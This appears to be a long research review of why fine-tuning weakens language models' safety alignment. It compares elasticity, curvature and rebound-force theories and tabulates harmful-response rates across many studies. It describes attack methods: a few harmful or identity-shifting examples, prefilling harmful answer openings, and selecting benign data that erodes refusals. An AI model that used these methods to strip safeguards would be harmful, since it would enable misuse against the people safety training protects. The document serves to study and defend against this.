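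Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The largest gap was 0.227 against 0.323, for Llama3-8B on Alpaca, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721, for Llama2-7B on TruthfulQA. However, the two directions use different target texts, and the randomness of a text limits how low a model's expected loss can go. If earlier checkpoints produce more predictable answers, training towards them will give a lower loss whether or not the model has any tendency to return.

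The rebound experiments are more informative. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The drop was steep for the first few negative examples and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the model nearing its pretrained state.

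Elasticity alone can't easily explain why the curves cross. A pull towards the pretrained state would bring all the models to the same place, but it wouldn't carry the most heavily trained model past the rest.

The early drop was faster in larger models (Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (TinyLlama checkpoints at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). On the film reviews, Ji and colleagues also found rebound in a 72-billion-parameter model and when they used DPO for the negative stage. They found it too when they trained on negative reviews first and then positive ones, so the effect isn't specific to desirable behaviour.

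In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide a test from outside the original group, using models that already had safety training. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, choosing the examples by the size of the gradient each produced. They then measured how far each model was from its pretrained version and from the safety-trained version they started with, and how often harmful requests succeeded.

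| Model | Examples chosen | KL divergence, pretrained model | KL divergence, aligned model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
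| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Before fine-tuning, 2.1% of harmful requests succeeded with Qwen and 3.2% with LLaMA. The less safe models were closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But every fine-tuning set had 3,000 examples, so the differences in their effects must come from their content, which the theorem does not include.

Bach and colleagues also checked whether the large gradients pointed from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones. They found a weak tendency in the last layer (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers. They describe the high-gradient examples as mostly short-answer tasks, which an aligned model would normally answer at length, so some of the movement towards the pretrained model may be a change of style.

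### Curvature

Training on an unrelated task can weaken a model's safety, even if safety depends on only a few of the directions in which its weights can move. This is surprising because a model with a billion weights can move in a billion independent directions, so unrelated training should miss those few almost entirely. Springer and colleagues formalize this argument to explain why it fails.

They define the safety loss as the fall in the average log-probability of a set of ideal answers. They also assume that the model reproduces the distribution of those answers perfectly before fine-tuning, which makes the safety loss a KL divergence. For a small change in weights $\Delta\theta$, it is then

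$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature of the safety loss in that direction. The safety loss rises quickly when the weights move along a sharply curved direction and barely changes when they move along a flat one. If $d$ of the $n$ directions are sharp, a random update puts only about $d/n$ of its squared length into them, which is one part in a million if a thousand of a billion directions are sharp.

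Real fine-tuning updates aren't random, and Springer and colleagues give three conditions under which they cause harm, together called the alignment instability condition. The safety loss must be sharply curved in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest. The gradient of the new task must start out almost perpendicular to the sharply curved directions. As the weights change, that gradient must turn towards those directions.

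A model with just two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the mechanism. Both start at zero. The task loss is $-a + \kappa ab$ and the safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda b^2$, so only $b$ matters for safety. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\dot a = 1 - \kappa b, \qquad \dot b = -\kappa a$$

At the start $\dot b$ is zero, and training moves only $a$. But as $a$ grows, the term $\kappa ab$ means that lowering $b$ also reduces the fine-tuning loss. Early on, $a \approx t$ and $b \approx -\kappa t^2/2$, so the safety loss is about $\lambda\kappa^2 t^4/8$, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. With $\lambda = 100$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the safety loss rises from 0.125 at $t = 1$ to 2.0 at $t = 2$.

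A defence that checks only the initial gradient would not detect the problem in this example. Removing the $b$ component of every update would work, because the sharp direction stays fixed. In a real model the sharp directions may rotate during training, so the defence would have to keep recalculating them.

Springer and colleagues generalize this result with a quartic law. They claim that early in training, the safety loss grows at least in proportion to $\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest curvature among the sharp directions and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the path bends into them. This formula counts the curvature twice under the paper's formal definition of $\gamma$, which already includes it. In the toy model, that definition gives $\gamma = \sqrt{\lambda}\,\kappa$, and the proof in the appendix arrives at $\gamma^2 t^4$, without the extra $\lambda$. The law applies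 only when the gradient starts almost perpendicular to the sharp directions. If the gradient starts with a clear component along them, the loss grows as $t^2$ from the first step.

### Does the proof make the loss inevitable?

Springer and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their claim that the loss of alignment is "inevitable" under these conditions. Their lower bound is a term that grows as $t^4$ minus an error that may grow as $t^3$. If the error does grow that way, it is larger than the first term when $t$ is small. At $t = 0.1$, for example, $t^3$ is ten times $t^4$. The bound can therefore fall below zero in the early period that the law describes.

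A more careful estimate of the error can't rescue the result, because there are cases in which all three conditions hold and the quartic growth doesn't happen. Keep the task loss of the toy model and change the safety loss to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(b + \tfrac{\kappa a^2}{2}\right)^2$$

At the starting point, this safety loss has the same curvature as before, the gradient is still perpendicular to the sharp direction, and the path bends towards that direction just as strongly. But the safe settings of the weights now lie along the curve $b = -\kappa a^2/2$, which training follows almost exactly. At $t = 2$ the safety loss is about 0.0002 instead of 2.0. Whether a bending path leaves the safe region depends on how the region bends, and the three conditions describe the region only at the starting point.

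The paper's appendix deals with part of this problem by allowing the sharp directions to rotate during training. The stated condition for quartic growth is that $\gamma$ exceeds $\rho$, a constant that reflects the speed of rotation. But in the proof, rotation subtracts $\rho t^2$ from a drift of $\gamma t^2/2$, so the proof guarantees drift only if $\gamma$ exceeds $2\rho$. Springer and colleagues didn't measure $\gamma$ or $\rho$ in a language model, and they say that calculating the necessary second derivatives takes too much computation.

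The theory measures loss as KL divergence from the ideal answers, which rises when a model starts to comply with harmful requests but also when it refuses in different words. Even a complete proof of the quartic law would therefore show only that the model's answers to safety prompts had changed.

### Tests of the curvature theory

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of the theory. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, separately for each weight matrix and after compressing the gradients to 4,096 dimensions, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. This is weaker support than it appears, because if each answer contributes one gradient, the matrix can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096 for any model. Springer and colleagues also note that the Fisher matrices of neural networks tend to have a few dominant eigenvalues. They didn't report the same measurement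 on text unrelated to safety.

They then fine-tuned two small instruct models on seven datasets, most of them with 100 examples. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 1.77 |
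| Alpaca, random | 2.68 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| School mathematics | 3.63 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, chosen to weaken safety | 3.15 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but LLaMA scored 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics, compared with 1.11 before training. They used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the rate may have been too low for LoRA to change this model much. These two exceptions are consistent with the theory, which allows for weak coupling, but they are evidence against the idea that harm is unavoidable in practice.

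To predict these scores, Springer and colleagues calculated how far each model's total weight change extended into the sharp directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was larger for the bad advice and the openly harmful answers than for the harmless tasks, but it did not distinguish the specially chosen Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the overlap was not clearly related to harm.

The overlap also doesn't show whether the path was curved or straight, because an update that moved into the sharp directions from the first step would produce the same total. Calculating the overlap requires the weights of the fine-tuned model, so developers can't do it from the dataset alone, although the paper suggests they can. Testing the quartic law itself would require a series of early checkpoints, which Springer and colleagues don't report.

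### The dispute over a distinct safety subspace

The curvature theory assumes that safety depends on a small part of weight space. As evidence, Springer and colleagues cite *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which tested this by pruning (setting chosen weights to zero). Pruning a particular 3% of the weights destroyed the model's safety but left its general abilities largely intact, while pruning a random 3% had little effect.

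Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct*. They searched the weights and activations of five open models for directions that govern only safety, and found none. The directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened unsafe behaviour, and harmful and harmless prompts produced overlapping activations.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of separation. Pruning shows that a model needs certain weights to refuse requests but not to do well on ordinary benchmarks. It doesn't show that those weights have no other function. They might also affect how fully a model answers a harmful request once it has agreed to help. Wei and colleagues also found that small-scale fine-tuning attacks still succeeded when they limited how much the safety-critical weights could change. Fine-tuning can therefore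 break safety by changing other weights, even though removing the safety-critical ones is enough to break it.

The curvature theory requires the directions that safety depends on to be few and sharp, but they need not serve only safety. However, if ordinary tasks rely on the same directions, as Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest, the gradient of an ordinary task will probably have a component along them from the start. The gradient is then no longer nearly perpendicular to them, as the theory requires, and safety declines through direct overlap, without curvature. Researchers could check this by measuring how much of the first gradient on a harmless dataset lies in the sharp directions. Springer and colleagues report the overlap only for the finished run.

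### Driving and rebound forces

Huang and colleagues measure safety with an alignment score $S$, the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer to a prompt drawn at random from a chosen set. This score corresponds directly to the rates reported in experiments.

In the simplest case, an answer is a single token, and every token is either aligned (a refusal, say) or non-aligned. Let $\pi^+$ be the model's total probability of giving an aligned token and $\pi^- = 1 - \pi^+$ the rest. Write $\tilde\pi^+$ for the distribution over tokens given that the answer is aligned, $\tilde\pi^-$ for the distribution given that it isn't, and $p$ for the distribution of targets in the fine-tuning data. If training on a token changes only that token's own logit, the kernel is the identity matrix, and one training step changes the score by

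$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,\pi^+\pi^-\Big[\underbrace{(\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)^\top p}_{\text{driving force}} \; \underbrace{-\;\pi^+\sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^+)^2 + \pi^-\sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^-)^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

The driving force depends on the new data and is positive when the targets resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers. Each sum of squares measures how narrow a set of answers is. It equals 1 when the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 when the model is equally likely to give any of ten answers.

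Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.9 and has two equally likely ways of complying. If it always refuses in the same way, the rebound force is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = -0.85$. If it has ten equally likely refusals, the force is $-0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = -0.04$. So in this simple case, a model with a single refusal should lose its tendency to refuse far more easily than a model with varied refusals.

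The factor $\pi^+\pi^-$ scales both forces. It is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time and 0.0099 when it refuses 99% of the time, so the score of a very safe model hardly moves at first and then falls faster. This qualifies a claim by Huang and colleagues that strong alignment makes a model easier to reverse. If aligned and non-aligned answers are equally narrow, the rebound force times this factor is largest when $S$ is about 0.79 and approaches 0 as $S$ approaches 1. The claim still holds for the log-odds of an aligned answer, because the factor cancels on that scale.

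The rebound "force" is a term in the formula that comes from the gap between the model's probabilities and the targets, and it acts only while the model trains. If the fine-tuning data match the model's current answers exactly, the rebound and driving forces cancel. The formula doesn't include the pretrained model, so rebound in this sense isn't a return to pretraining. When the driving force is close to zero, the score moves towards the point where the two halves of the rebound term balance, which is 50% for equally narrow sets of answers.

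For multi-token answers, Huang and colleagues sum the same expression over every position, weighting each by the probability that the model reaches it. Early tokens therefore carry more weight, which fits with evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Huang and colleagues also replace the identity matrix with the full kernel and adopt Ren and Sutherland's assumption that the pattern of influence between examples stays fairly stable. They can't measure the forces in a real model because the distributions and the kernel are far too large. They present their experiments as checks on whether the model behaves as the theory predicts.

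### Tests of reversal, data diversity and faster re-alignment

Huang and colleagues started from base models so that earlier safety training wouldn't interfere. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B a short round of general instruction training, followed by further stages that usually had 8,192 examples each. They repeated the runs with three random seeds. They left Qwen3-8B out of the safety tests because its base version already refuses some harmful requests.

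In the reversal test, models trained on safe answers to BeaverTails prompts quickly returned to their starting safety rate when they were then trained on unsafe answers, regardless of how long the safe stage had lasted. Likewise, models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice recovered within a few steps of training on good advice. The test can't show that the rebound force caused these reversals, though, because the second stage trains directly against the first, and a strong driving force would produce the same quick reversal.

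The test of data diversity comes closer to testing the theory. Huang and colleagues prepared four sets of safe answers to the harmful instructions published by Qi and colleagues: one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, natural refusals generated by Qwen3-8B, and those natural refusals rewritten in ten styles. After training models on each set, they fine-tuned them on either unsafe answers or Alpaca, which has little to do with safety. Models trained on narrower sets started with a lower safety rate, and they lost safety faster than other models did from the same safety rate. This also happened with Alpaca, which supports the theory because the driving force should be small in that case.

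The four sets differ in more than diversity. A stock refusal is one short sentence, while a natural one is usually longer and may explain the danger, so the diverse sets probably gave the models more text to learn from. Huang and colleagues also trained and tested the models on the same harmful instructions, so the result may not extend to requests outside that set.

The most original prediction, which Huang and colleagues call the rehearsal priming effect, is that a model that has learned safe behaviour and lost it will improve faster when it trains on the safe data again than a model with the same refusal rate but no such history. Suppose a model refuses half the time, with ten equally likely refusals and ten equally likely ways of complying, and is trained towards one of the refusals. The driving force is 0.1 and the rebound force is zero. If earlier training has left 70% of a second model's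 refusals on the target sentence, but it also refuses only half the time, the driving force is 0.7 and the rebound force is −0.2, for a total of 0.5. The second model therefore improves five times as fast.

To test it, Huang and colleagues trained models on safe data for between 128 and 1,024 steps, reversed the training until the safety rate was within half a percentage point of its original level, and then trained on the safe data again. The longer the first stage, the faster the models improved in the third. The pattern was similar for film reviews and for misaligned advice, though they had only 44 test prompts for misalignment and so had to allow a difference of up to three percentage points from the original level.

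They also looked for traces of the first stage. For Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of the safe answers was −1.376 before any safety training. After training and reversal, it was −1.152 for models with 128 steps of safe training and −1.041 for those with 1,024. The models with 1,024 steps therefore gave tokens in the safe answers about 1.4 times their original probability on average, even though their safety rate had returned to baseline. The results for misaligned advice went in the same direction but were noisier.

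This is good evidence that a model can keep traces of training that its behaviour no longer shows. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because the model may have retained only the wording of the safe answers and nothing about safety, and almost any theory predicts that familiar text is relearned faster. The practical worry is that misalignment could leave traces too. A developer might retrain a misaligned model until it passes every test, and a few further steps on bad data could then make it misaligned again, when a model that had never been misaligned would need more.

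### Where the predictions differ

| | Elasticity | Curvature | Driving and rebound forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines how much harm a dataset does | Its size relative to the safety data | How strongly the task bends the path into sharp directions | How closely its answers resemble the model's safe or unsafe ones |
| How safety declines | Quickly at first, then more slowly | Slowly at first, then as $t^4$ | Slowly while refusals are nearly certain, then faster |
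| Where the model is heading | Its pretrained state | Nowhere in particular | The point where the forces balance |
| Whether old safety training still matters once behaviour is back at baseline | No | Not addressed | Yes, because it speeds up retraining |
| What would make safety last longer | More safety data | Updates that track the sharp directions as they move | More varied safety data |

Existing experiments favour the forces account on whether a model's training history matters. Ji and colleagues' elasticity theory does not explain why a model that has returned to its old behaviour would relearn safety faster or keep a higher probability on the safe answers. Huang and colleagues consider their results compatible with elasticity only if something is added to the theory. Elasticity does worst on the effect of a dataset's content, since Bach and colleagues and Springer and colleagues both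 found large differences between datasets of equal size.

How fast the decline happens is still an open question. The steep early drops that Ji and colleagues observed don't refute the quartic law, because they trained on data that directly opposed the earlier training stage, so the gradient probably wasn't perpendicular to the sharp directions. A fair comparison would use a harmless dataset, an instruct model and a checkpoint after every update, and would track both the log-probability of refusals and the harmful-response rate. Under the forces account, the harmful-response rate can rise slowly at first and then speed up because of the factor $\pi^+\pi^-$, which would look much like a quartic law. That factor disappears in log-odds, so a slow start that remained there would be evidence for curvature.

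## Experiments that measure safety before and after fine-tuning

In 2023 Qi and colleagues measured how often two assistants, Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave harmful answers before and after fine-tuning. Many later experiments reuse their test prompts, now known as HEx-PHI. The training data was of three kinds. The first was openly harmful. The second, identity-shifting data, contained nothing toxic but trained the model to present itself as completely obedient. The third was benign and came from Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. The rates below count only answers that GPT-4 gave the worst score, 5.

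| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
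| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama-2 run with ten harmful examples took only five updates. The benign runs lasted one epoch, and the Llama-2 ones used the officially recommended settings. Fine-tuning on Alpaca still raised Llama-2's harmful answers from about 1 in 330 to 53 in 330, far more than sampling error could explain. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to succeed after benign training than requests in other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered some categories better than others, or that the pretraining text may be responsible.

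### Results on newer models

Fine-tuning on openly harmful data still removes refusals from newer open models. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. The models' harmful-response rates rose from 0.3–8.7% to 96–97%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples were enough to raise Gemma-2-2B's rate above 70% on three benchmarks.

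In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives higher scores to compliant answers that are specific and convincing. For each model and tampering method, they tried 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method. Two larger models were also vulnerable in smaller trials with harmful data, where Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93.

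The results for benign data vary much more. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They also tracked scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model and method | Harmful answers: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
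|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

A hundred harmless examples therefore removed either most of the refusals or none, depending on how the researchers trained the model. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, but Llama lost almost 14 points on MMLU in 25 updates. Their learning rate for full fine-tuning was two and a half times the one in Qi and colleagues' benign runs. The 75% figure comes from a rather aggressive run, and a careful developer may see much less damage.

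*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to the LoRA figure. After LoRA training on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average harm score went from 1.01 to 1.00 on a scale of 1 to 5.

LoRA does not reliably preserve safety, though. *HyperSafe* (2026) found that LoRA training on a range of harmless datasets raised average harmful-response rates from 1–5% to 19–31%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that one epoch of LoRA training on Dolly substantially raised StrongREJECT scores, to 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B. That experiment used a learning rate of 0.0005, which is high even for LoRA.

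### Safety in the first few tokens

Safety may be lost this quickly because safety training changes little beyond the opening of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI prompts. When they forced the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful-response rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A base model will usually continue a refusal once it has started one, so a developer can make it look safe on a standard test by changing only the first few words of its responses.

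To see whether safety training really works this way, they gave the base and safety-trained versions the same harmful answers to read. At each token position $k$, they compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

$$D\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so the two models continue a harmful answer in similar ways once it has begun. Some of the early divergence may be unrelated to safety, because a chat model also opens ordinary answers differently from a base model.

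To test whether this matters for behaviour, the researchers prefilled the opening tokens of a harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat write the rest. When the model wrote its own opening, almost none of its responses to these requests were harmful. With 5 tokens supplied, 42.1% were harmful, and with 40 tokens, 57.0% were. The model still avoided a harmful response 43% of the time after 40 harmful tokens, so the effect of its safety training was not confined entirely to the opening.

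Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the model's predictions most on the opening tokens. The loss and gradients were largest there, and the harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. This fits Ren and Sutherland's formula, though with benign data the gap between the model's prediction and the training target on the opening token should usually be much smaller.

Qi, Panda and colleagues tried two changes to training. In the first, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 safety examples, many of which started with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. After this training, prefilling 40 tokens of a harmful answer produced harmful responses only 4.5% of the time. The model also lost less safety during later fine-tuning on benign data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

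The second change was a new fine-tuning loss that limits how far the model can move at each token position. It multiplies the ordinary gradient for token $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the limit. At the start the two models are identical and the weight is 1. Suppose training has raised a target token's log-probability by 1. With $\beta_t = 2$, the value for tokens two to five, the weight falls to 0.24. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the value after the fifth token, it is still 0.95. The model can therefore go on learning the body of an answer after its opening has almost stopped changing.

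With this loss, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's harmful-response rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary SFT. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, a dialogue summarization dataset, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the constraint lowered accuracy by about 4 points. These results are stronger evidence for the few-token account than the KL measurement is, because protecting the opening tokens preserved most of the model's safety.

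Two later papers qualify this account. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each position in a response. Standard DPO still had an average effect of 3.3 at positions 20 to 100, and a staged curriculum raised this to 9.0. How far into a response safety training has an effect therefore depends on the training method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations still contain a detectable signal of harm far into a harmful response, even though the model keeps writing it.

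### Why some harmless data does more damage

Harmless datasets differ greatly in their effects on safety, and the same dataset can affect one model and not another. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured harmful-response rates after ordinary SFT. For Llama-2, the rates were 23.4% after SAMSum, 15.4% after a database-query task and 3.3% after GSM8K. For Gemma-1.1-7B, all three rates were below 3%. A developer therefore can't label a dataset safe or unsafe without naming the model and the training settings.

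Guo and colleagues found that leaving out harmless examples with conflicting gradients reduced the damage from fine-tuning in most cases, but the remaining examples still removed most refusals. They were testing a common explanation for the damage, that certain harmless examples produce gradients resembling those of harmful ones. If these examples caused most of the damage, a dataset without them should be safe. The researchers selected the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict according to each of two earlier scoring methods. On the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two sets led to harmful-response rates of 52.7% and 66.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. On a version with extra safety training, one method's set did more damage than the random set (70.6% against 63.4%).

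Wang, Hu and colleagues looked instead at how the model responded to each prompt before training. They built four sets of 100 harmless requests with identical target answers, but worded so that the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of them before training. After training on each set, the model's average harm scores on a separate set of harmful requests were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Since the answers were the same, their content can't explain the increase. The experiment used only one random seed, so the small difference between the two middle scores means little, but the overall trend is clear.

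This result also helps explain how harmless data can have a large effect. A harmless request that the model would have refused leaves a large gap on the opening token. But a large gap isn't sufficient to produce this effect. After training on some of the other datasets, the model stopped refusing the training prompts but still refused most harmful requests.

Similarity between the fine-tuning data and the original safety data may matter for a related reason. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Hsiung and colleagues that links such similarity to the collapse of safety. Similar prompts are likely to share more of the weights that produce refusals. But similarity doesn't determine what the model learns to do with those prompts, and training on similar prompts with refusals as targets should strengthen safety.

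The effects of the answers' format are hard to separate from the effects of their content. Short answers can produce unusually large gradients, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that an unadjusted gradient score ranked short answers as riskier even when they did no more damage than longer ones.

### Scoring single examples

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the risk of each training example from the direction it moves the weights. They trained two reference models from the same starting model, one with DPO on safety data and the other with SFT on unsafe data. They then subtracted the starting weights from each to get a "safety" direction and a "danger" direction. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Its safety score fell slowly at first, then collapsed after most of the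 movement had happened.

To score an example $z$, they calculate the change $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one gradient step on it would make to each weight matrix $m$. They scale each change to length 1, so that long and short answers compete on equal terms, and add up

$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

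The hats mean that each direction also has length 1. If a matrix's update has a cosine similarity of 0.03 with the danger direction and −0.01 with the safety direction, that matrix adds 0.04 to the score.

They then sorted the examples into five groups of 1,000 by score and trained a separate model on each group. These are the harmful-response rates for Dolly, with a danger direction derived from the BeaverTails safety dataset:

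| Model | Highest scores | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The paper's main test is whether the five groups come out in the predicted order, and they did in 10 of 12 settings (three models, two datasets and two danger directions). Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, so chance is a poor explanation. None of the earlier methods tested got the order right in more than one of six settings. Scores from Qwen3-8B also put the groups in the right order for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, so a developer could screen data on a smaller model. The paper gives no accuracy figure for single examples.

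The method is less impressive at separating the highest and lowest groups. The gap between them averaged 49.9 points, compared with 43.8 for a reward model that rated the safety of each example. With the paper's other danger direction, derived from the Aegis dataset, the gap averaged only 44.5. The scores also depend on which model weights the researchers use to calculate them. When they used a less sensitive starting point, the rate for Qwen3-8B's highest group fell from 71% to 38%.

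The danger direction is also hard to interpret because it came from SFT, while the safety direction came from DPO. The contrast between them partly reflects the two training methods, so any SFT run might drift towards "danger" simply because of the training method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues showed that moving the weights along the danger direction makes a model less safe, but that doesn't separate the direction's harmful part from the part that any SFT would produce. A second reference model, trained by SFT on safe answers, would help to separate them.

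### Lost refusal, lost ability and new harmful intent

A high harmful-response rate can describe models that have changed in very different ways.

| Outcome | Typical behaviour | What would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost refusal | Gives competent help with harmful requests | Harmful requests, with answers graded for usefulness |
| Lost general ability | Agrees to help but answers badly | Ordinary ability tests alongside the harmful requests |
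| New harmful intent | Offers hostile or deceptive answers to harmless questions | Open-ended questions that ask for nothing harmful |

Most of the evidence on benign fine-tuning suggests that models lose refusal behavior. *DataShield* (2026) found that Llama3-8B's activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts after benign training, but its tendency to comply had risen. After fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues restored refusals by training it on ten safety examples, which brought the harmful-response rate back to 0%. Starting the answer with a refusal cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version of Llama with extensive extra safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with less. The models evidently kept much of what they needed to refuse.

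Fine-tuning can weaken a model's abilities along with its refusals, which makes harmfulness scores harder to interpret. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama model gave harmful answers 71.2% of the time but scored only 28.0% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. Such a model probably couldn't give much practical help with a dangerous task. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without limiting lost ability, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Benchmarks can also overstate lost ability. Hossain and colleagues traced 8 points of another model's drop on MMLU-Pro to its failure to use the requested answer format.

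These harmful-response rates cannot show whether fine-tuning has made a model give harmful answers to harmless prompts, as happens in emergent misalignment, because every test prompt is a harmful request.

### Prompts, learning rates and judges

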